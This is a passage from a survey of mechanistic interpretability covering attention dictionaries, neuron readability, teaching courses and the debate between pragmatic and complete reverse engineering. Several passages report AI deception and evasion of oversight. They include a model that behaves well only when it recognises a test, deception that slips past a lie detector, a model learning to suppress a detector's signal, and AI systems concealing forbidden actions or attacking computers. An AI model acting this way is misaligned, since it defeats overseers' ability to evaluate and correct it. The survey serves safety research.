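| Low-rank sparse attention | Many small heads, few of them active at once | Queries, keys and a softmax | The original heads, and broad jobs such as copying as single units |
| Query and key transcoders | Separate features for queries and for keys | The attention pattern, approximately | Any account of what the head writes |

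An attention-output autoencoder changes the least. The heads run as usual, and the dictionary then describes their combined output as a sum of a few features. Because that output is a weighted average of values, one can divide a feature's input exactly among the heads and the tokens they read. If e is the direction that the feature detects, its input at position i is:

Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (eᵀ W_OV^h x_j) + a constant

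Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.8 and another a weight of 0.2, and the terms in brackets are 5 and 1. The first token then supplies 4.0 of the feature's input and the second 0.2. The formula takes the attention weights as given, so, like the OV tables of the one-layer model, it doesn't explain why the head attends to one token more than another.

Multi-token transcoders and low-rank sparse attention replace the whole attention layer. A unit in a multi-token transcoder can draw on several heads at once, which suits a computation spread across heads. Low-rank sparse attention stays closer to the original design, but each of its small heads writes in only one direction. Reproducing a head that copies any token could therefore take 64 or more of them, all with the same attention pattern, which would hide the original head's single simple rule.

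Query and key transcoders are meant to explain where a head attends. They write each query and key as a sum of a few features, so the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features, as in the method of Kamath and colleagues. With 10,000 features on each side, there are 100 million possible pairs. Many of these pairs may never occur in real text, so a large weight between two features can be interference here too. Turner and colleagues found the same mixture of helpful, harmful and ineffective weights in the QK circuits of their one-layer model.

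Gao and colleagues credit Kamath and colleagues with progress on attention patterns but say the resulting circuits are usually not simple, because each connection draws on many heads. Weight-sparse models avoid much of this difficulty because the dimensions inside their heads are already usable units, but this approach only works for models trained to be sparse from the start.

### The return to neurons

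All these dictionaries rest on the assumption that a model's own neurons are too tangled to study directly. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, challenged this assumption. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had led a 2023 project at OpenAI that found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. The essay's working hypothesis is that much of the apparent tangle came from flawed architectures and weak tools.

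Neurons in many current models can be strongly positive or negative, so Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata argues that a neuron's jobs tend to develop from one another. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes.

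*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the detailed evidence, from the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each MLP layer in this model consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers kept only the strongest 7.8 per cent of neuron activations in the chosen experts, the loss rose by 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had either a single function or one that mattered far more than the others.

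AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron. A second model used the description to tell passages where the neuron fires from random text, and was right 95 per cent of the time. This is fairly easy, since a description like "mentions of Colorado" rules out most random passages. Predicting the neuron's activation on each token is harder. Replacing a removed neuron's strong activations with predicted ones repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

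inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested the claim about sparsity on 23 open models. The post points out that Goodfire left one expert, which is active on every token, untouched. Counting it raises the share of neurons kept from 7.8 to about 18 per cent, or to 12 per cent if one ranks all the active neurons together. Allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent between the smallest model and the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. Even if each neuron has a short description, nobody can read 286,000 of them to understand one prediction.

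These figures are also not comparable with those for pruning virtual weights, because Goodfire chose a new set of neurons for every token, while Turner and colleagues permanently removed weights from the whole model. A neuron that Goodfire removed at one position could be essential at the next.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, start from what a neuron writes rather than what makes it fire. A neuron always writes along the same direction, so it may have the same effect even when it fires on unrelated texts. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John".

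In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented something related to the fact. Facts distributed across many neurons can therefore still be readable, though a single neuron rarely holds one.

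Using neurons also requires no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The studies weaken the argument that MLP layers are unreadable without a learned dictionary, but they don't show that neurons are the best units for every purpose. They also barely address attention, because heads have no neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition-like compression in the residual stream, where the need for space is much greater, but not in the neurons. Heads read from and write to that stream, so researchers might still need learned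 features to explain attention, even if they can use MLP neurons as they are.

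## The courses and tools that teach the method, and how research has moved away from them

In the exercises Anthropic published in 2021, readers write out a model's weights by hand. In later courses, learners write code and run it on trained models, with many of the circuits already described as worked examples. The courses still teach people to reverse-engineer small transformers, but since 2025 some of the researchers who wrote the courses have given up complete reverse engineering as their main aim, while others in the field have defended it.

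### From videos to a full course

Neel Nanda produced much of the early material, including a long glossary and video walkthroughs of the 2021 framework paper, the induction heads paper and the study of indirect objects in GPT-2 small. In late 2022 Nanda added a step-by-step guide for beginners, with a test for each stage. For example, a beginner should be able to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits before starting on transformers. Nanda recommended spending at least a third of the time writing code, because simple experiments on small models take minutes.

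Those experiments need a model's intermediate values, but most programs for running language models discard them and return only the logits. Nanda's 2022 library TransformerLens loads open models such as GPT-2 and names each intermediate value. A researcher can then save any of these values, or replace one while the model is running, which is all that ablation and activation patching require.

Redwood Research, which developed causal scrubbing, taught people in person. At its Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in 2022, programmers built neural networks from scratch. The following winter, participants in a second programme, REMIX, investigated behaviours of small language models.

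ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, began by adapting MLAB's curriculum. Callum McDougall, who led the study of copy suppression, wrote most of ARENA's interpretability exercises. ARENA teaches in person in London and publishes its exercises online. In a typical exercise, the learner reads an explanation, completes an unfinished function, runs an automatic test and can then open a worked solution. BlueDot, a non-profit that runs courses on AI safety, offers a version with the same topics. Its *Transformers and Mechanistic Interpretability* starts with building, training and sampling from a transformer, then moves on to TransformerLens and induction heads, followed by six optional topics.

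Some newer tools need little or no code, such as the HeadVis pages that opened on the website Neuronpedia in June 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November 2026, comes with notebooks that reproduce key findings from the methods it covers.

### From an empty file to an induction head

ARENA's first interpretability exercises have the learner write a copy of GPT-2, including its embedding, attention layers, MLP layers and unembedding. The learner can check the copy by loading GPT-2's published weights into it and confirming that its logits match the original's. It is easy to leave out the mask that stops each position from attending to later ones. A model trained without the mask can read the next token instead of predicting it, so its loss falls suspiciously low. The exercise teaches what each matrix does and its shape, which the learner needs for everything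 that follows.

The learner then uses TransformerLens to run a model and cache (save) its activations for later inspection. For a text of 100 tokens, GPT-2 small produces 144 attention patterns, each a table of 100 by 100 weights. Looking through them, the learner can see that some heads attend mostly to the previous token, some to the current one and some to the first. This is a quick way to form guesses, but a pattern on one text may have several explanations.

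To test for induction, the learner gives a two-layer attention-only model a sequence of, say, 50 random tokens, followed by the same sequence again. No model can predict random tokens, so the average loss on the first copy should be at least 10.8 nats, the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size (about 50,000). The loss falls sharply on the second copy if the model can do induction.

A head's induction score is the average attention that tokens in the second copy give to the token 49 positions back, which is the one that followed their first occurrence. A head that spread its attention evenly over the text so far would score about 0.014, and a perfect induction head would score 1. A learner who miscounts by one and measures attention 50 positions back will find duplicate-token heads instead, while measuring 1 position back would find previous-token heads. The exercise replaces judging attention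 patterns by eye with a score that a program can compute for every head in a model.

A high score doesn't show that the model uses the head, so the learner removes one head at a time and measures the loss on the second copy. The loss rises when the learner removes an induction head. It also rises when they remove the previous-token head in the first layer, although direct logit attribution assigns little of the output to that head. Comparing the ablation and attribution results teaches the difference between a head's direct effect on the logits and its effect through later heads.

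In the last part of the session, the learner examines the weights, starting with an induction head's OV table, to check how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. The full table would take up about 10 gigabytes, but the two thin matrices that multiply to form it take up only about 26 megabytes, so the learner keeps them separate and computes a few columns at a time. On the QK side, the learner then checks that the previous-token head attends one position back and that the induction head's keys match tokens through the previous-token head's output. This check distinguishes K-composition from pointer arithmetic, which could give the same results on the earlier tests.

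### The other circuits used as exercises

The optional topics that BlueDot lists cover several of the circuits described earlier:

| Exercise | Behaviour under study | Main skill |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Adding two numbers and taking the remainder | Recognising trigonometric functions in the weights |
| Indirect objects | Choosing between two names | Activation patching and path patching |
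| Balanced brackets | Deciding whether every bracket has a partner | Tracing a yes-or-no answer back through the layers |
| Superposition and sparse autoencoders | Storing more features than dimensions | Using a sparse dictionary |
| Othello | Predicting legal moves in the board game | Reading the state of the board from activations |
| Function vectors | Inferring a task from examples | Adding a vector to change what a model does |

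The bracket classifier came to ARENA from Redwood's programmes. It is a three-layer transformer with two heads in each layer, and unlike GPT-2 it can attend in both directions. It classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A balanced string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and from any position to the end, the opening brackets don't outnumber the closing ones. The string ")(" meets the first condition but fails the second at its last bracket.

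The transformer checks these conditions at all positions at once, whereas a programmer would probably read the string one bracket at a time. From an opening bracket, a first-layer head attends about equally to the rest of the string, so its output depends on the average balance of opening and closing brackets there. Later layers use these averages to decide whether either condition fails.

This classifier has the same weakness as Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit, because an extra bracket barely changes the average over a long string. A learner who understands the mechanism can use this weakness to search for long unbalanced strings that the classifier accepts, which is harder than repeating the explanation.

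### What a solved example leaves out

The exercises specify which behaviour to study and what kind of circuit to look for, and an automatic test confirms the result. In research, it may not be clear whether a behaviour has a simple explanation. Nanda estimates that researchers often spend more than half of a project working out what is going on and what their plan should be. A learner could complete the whole induction session without practising this.

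The models used in courses also make the method look more reliable than it is. Courses teach modular addition with a network that has a clear trigonometric explanation, but most of the transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained on a similar task didn't arrange their numbers in neat circles. The attention-only models used in courses leave out the MLP layers that make the effects of heads hard to separate.

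Success is easy to recognise on repeated random tokens, because almost nothing except copying can lower the loss on the second copy, but ordinary text has no such signal. When Redwood tested the textbook account of induction heads on selected web text, that account recovered only 35 per cent of the heads' contribution. A learner could pass every test in the session and still believe the incomplete account. The random-token test also can't show whether a head does anything else, as the line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 does.

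Nanda warned about some of these problems from the start. In the 2022 guide, he told beginners to look for evidence against their explanation and to try small changes to the prompt that might break it. He said the most common mistake junior researchers made was building an elaborate explanation where a simple one would do. He advised them to always check whether bigrams, skip-trigrams, copying or induction could account for a behaviour, and to ask which results seem cherry-picked when reading a paper. Studying small models therefore also gives learners a list of simple explanations to rule out in larger ones.

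In 2025, Nanda advised beginners to spend less time on courses. He recommended learning the basics in a month at most and picking up the rest by doing research. He suggested spending the next two to four weeks on projects of one to five days each, chosen without worrying about their importance, and reviewing each one for at least an hour afterwards, before moving on to longer projects. He also advised beginners to try something else if they learn nothing from two hours of exploration.

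This plan answers the objection that learners always know the solution in advance, since a research project has no answer key. It helps less when learners can't tell a good explanation from a bad one. Nanda acknowledges that beginners often become confident in an idea before they have learned to recognise bad ones, and recommends finding a mentor.

The advice also shows how the subject has changed. Nanda's essential techniques in 2025 are activation patching, linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations), using sparse autoencoders, and looking at the texts that activate a component most. The list doesn't include multiplying out QK and OV tables. A suggested first exercise is to collect 32 happy and 32 sad prompts, average the model's activations on each set, and subtract the sad average from the happy one. Adding this vector to the residual stream should make the model's responses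 happier. The learner can do this without knowing which heads or neurons are involved.

### Doubts about complete reverse engineering

Some critics think the field chose the wrong goal. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that studying the smallest parts of such systems is a poor way to understand them. They doubted that anyone could compress the terabytes of a large model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They also considered the results meagre after years of effort. They recommended working from the top down instead, by identifying and controlling representations spread over many neurons.

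Small transformers give the compression argument some support, since path expansion turns even a one-layer model into more table entries than anyone can read. But understanding a mechanism can be useful without a complete account of the model. Potts's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives induction heads as an example. Their discovery led to better state space models, which keep a running summary of a text instead of attending back to each earlier token. Earlier versions struggled to recall exact tokens, and the induction task gave their designers a simple way to see the problem.

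Nanda, who works in the field, partly agrees with the critics. Robert Wiblin, summarising a 2025 interview with him for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, writes that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field is "probably dead". A forum post about the same interview, *interview neel nanda on the race to read ai minds*, quotes his reason. Nanda thinks models are too complex and messy for researchers to understand them well enough, so interpretability won't provide the robust guarantees that some people want from it.

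### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. The post's contributors include McDougall, ARENA's main writer, and Bilal Chughtai, who led the work that extended the Clock algorithm to other mathematical groups. The team now chooses a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and looks for a "proxy task", a measurable test on current models that should track progress on that problem. It tries the simplest methods first and develops more complicated ones only if those fail.

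Their main example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the measured rate rose to about 8 per cent. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did no better.

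*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents this as evidence that partial understanding can be enough. The researchers didn't know how the model detected a test, but they repaired an evaluation that had stopped working. The post also identifies possible side effects of the intervention as the weak point in such experiments. Some of the 8 per cent might reflect damage to the model instead of behaviour that its awareness had been hiding. Telling these apart requires further experiments, and perhaps some understanding of the mechanism.

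The team's second argument comes from its own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, it judged the autoencoders by how closely they reproduced a model's activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but the researchers couldn't tell what a smaller error would allow them to do. They learned more by testing specific predictions. For instance, they expected classifiers built on a few learned features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary classifiers, but they mostly didn't. The autoencoders were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model has information about a person or place.

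This is a good reason to distrust reconstruction error as a measure of progress, but a weaker argument against reverse engineering, because a sparse dictionary is only one way to attempt it. The post gives other reasons for pessimism, including self-repair, which distorts ablation results, and features that overlap across several layers. It also notes that models which use tools and write long chains of reasoning do much of their work over many steps rather than in a single prediction. The team found no sign that inherently interpretable models would become cheap enough to compete with the best ordinary ones.

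The team describes complete reverse engineering as "one bet among several" and doesn't call for it to stop, but says an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere. It still accepts understanding as a goal. In one proxy task, some researchers train a model to have a hidden objective, and others try to discover it. The team also expects the older skills to carry over. For example, choosing a pair of prompts for a patching experiment is much like choosing a small edit to a prompt to test why a model behaved deceptively.

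A proxy task can also mislead. The post's example is a lie detector that recognises only models that state in their reasoning that they are about to lie, so it could do well on a test set but miss more careful deception. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more broadly that a team that judges every method against simpler ones will keep whatever scores best, whether or not it explains anything. It adds that natural-language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, may neither score well nor explain the model. Researchers can't trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and the descriptions may include thoughts that the model never had.

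*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full time on pragmatic interpretability, so the approach extends well beyond one team.

### The defence of full understanding

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, replied the same month. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) begins its case for full understanding with a comparison to debugging software. A programmer can print a few values at a time and guess at the cause of an error, or use a debugger to see everything the program is doing. The debugger often reveals wrong assumptions that the programmer hadn't thought to test. Gao expects full understanding to matter most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model might be either scheming against its developers or well behaved.

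Gao also argues that someone who fixes a problem without knowing why the fix works can't tell when it will fail on future models. If subtracting a vector works on Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, that gives little reason to expect it to work on a model that represents tests differently. A mechanistic explanation might show which conditions the method depends on.

Gao also disputes the idea that only practical tasks provide feedback. Researchers can test an explanation of a feature by replacing the feature's real activations with predicted ones and measuring how much worse the model performs, and they can test a circuit with causal scrubbing. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests Gao can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones and gradually raise the standard. Gao takes this to mean that there is plenty of progress left to measure, but it equally supports the DeepMind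 team's view that complete reverse engineering remains far away.

Gao cites OpenAI's sparse circuits as evidence of progress since Wang and colleagues found their circuit in GPT-2 small. The older circuit has more than two dozen heads with 64 dimensions each and leaves the MLP layers unexplained. The newer circuits explain behaviours that Gao considers about as complex, using about half a dozen neurons and single head dimensions. They also pass a somewhat stricter test, in which the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over all the training text, not just over prompts for the task.

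The comparison favours the sparse models for two reasons that have little to do with better methods of analysis. OpenAI trained them to have small circuits, whereas nobody designed GPT-2 small for interpretability. Some of the tasks also look easier than choosing between names. For example, a single attention head with no MLP layer could learn to close a quotation mark. Gao acknowledges that creating new models makes the comparison harder, but guesses that researchers can extend the technique to existing ones. The next goal would be a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018. Gao hopes that recurring patterns in it would make the next model easier to understand.

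A commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding is possible even in principle, because a capable model contains more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, since being certain of an answer requires ruling out every hidden structure that could make it wrong. Gross and colleagues had the same problem in their proofs about much smaller models. Researchers could settle for answers that are very likely to be right, but the commenter sees little difference between this and pragmatic interpretability.

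Another commenter argues that detecting a behaviour and understanding its cause lead to different results when developers try to correct it. If they train a model to avoid setting off a detector, it may learn to suppress the signal and keep the behaviour. Someone who understands the cause could correct it directly, and the model might find it harder to get around that correction. This would be an advantage, but nobody has yet understood a frontier model well enough to test it.

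### Do readable neurons change the outlook?

Cammarata's October 2026 essay gave the ambitious side new evidence. In addition to the audits of language models, it describes a retrained, improved version of InceptionV1, the image network from the early Circuits project. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had seemed interpretable, but 99 to 100 per cent were in the new version, which had a modified architecture but the same size and training data. Cammarata also reinterprets the best-known examples of neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, one neuron that had appeared to respond to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape that they share.

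The same summary reports several objections. Christopher Potts, who had defended interpretability against its critics, considered the essay little more than a hunch. ARC's Jacob Hilton estimated that the field understands less than 0.01 per cent of what happens inside the best models, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture significantly. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Nanda also objected that Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely.

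Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's estimate that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main function, because the two measure different things. Even if researchers know what each neuron responds to, they still have to work out how the neurons work together. Newsroom America reports that Cammarata accepts this as an open question and thinks some readers have taken the claims too far.

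The descriptions also may not hold for every input. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) returns to the reasons Elhage and colleagues gave for reverse engineering in 2021. They hoped to explain unexpected harmful behaviour and perhaps to anticipate it in future models. Such behaviour may appear only in unusual situations, where a description based on ordinary text could be wrong. Readable neurons would make the search easier but wouldn't remove this problem.

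### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which started this line of work with transformers, has also changed direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim to understand neural networks fully, by splitting them into components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, it has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies models' thinking at higher levels of description, without always working up from individual components.

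One reason is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to monitor it. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey therefore wants methods that inspect activations directly. The team is also investigating real incidents in which AI systems attacked people's computer systems or tried to conceal forbidden actions. Investigators need to find out quickly what a model was responding to when it acted.

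These reasons concern what safety work needs now. Unlike Nanda's, they would hold even if complete reverse engineering could succeed with enough time.
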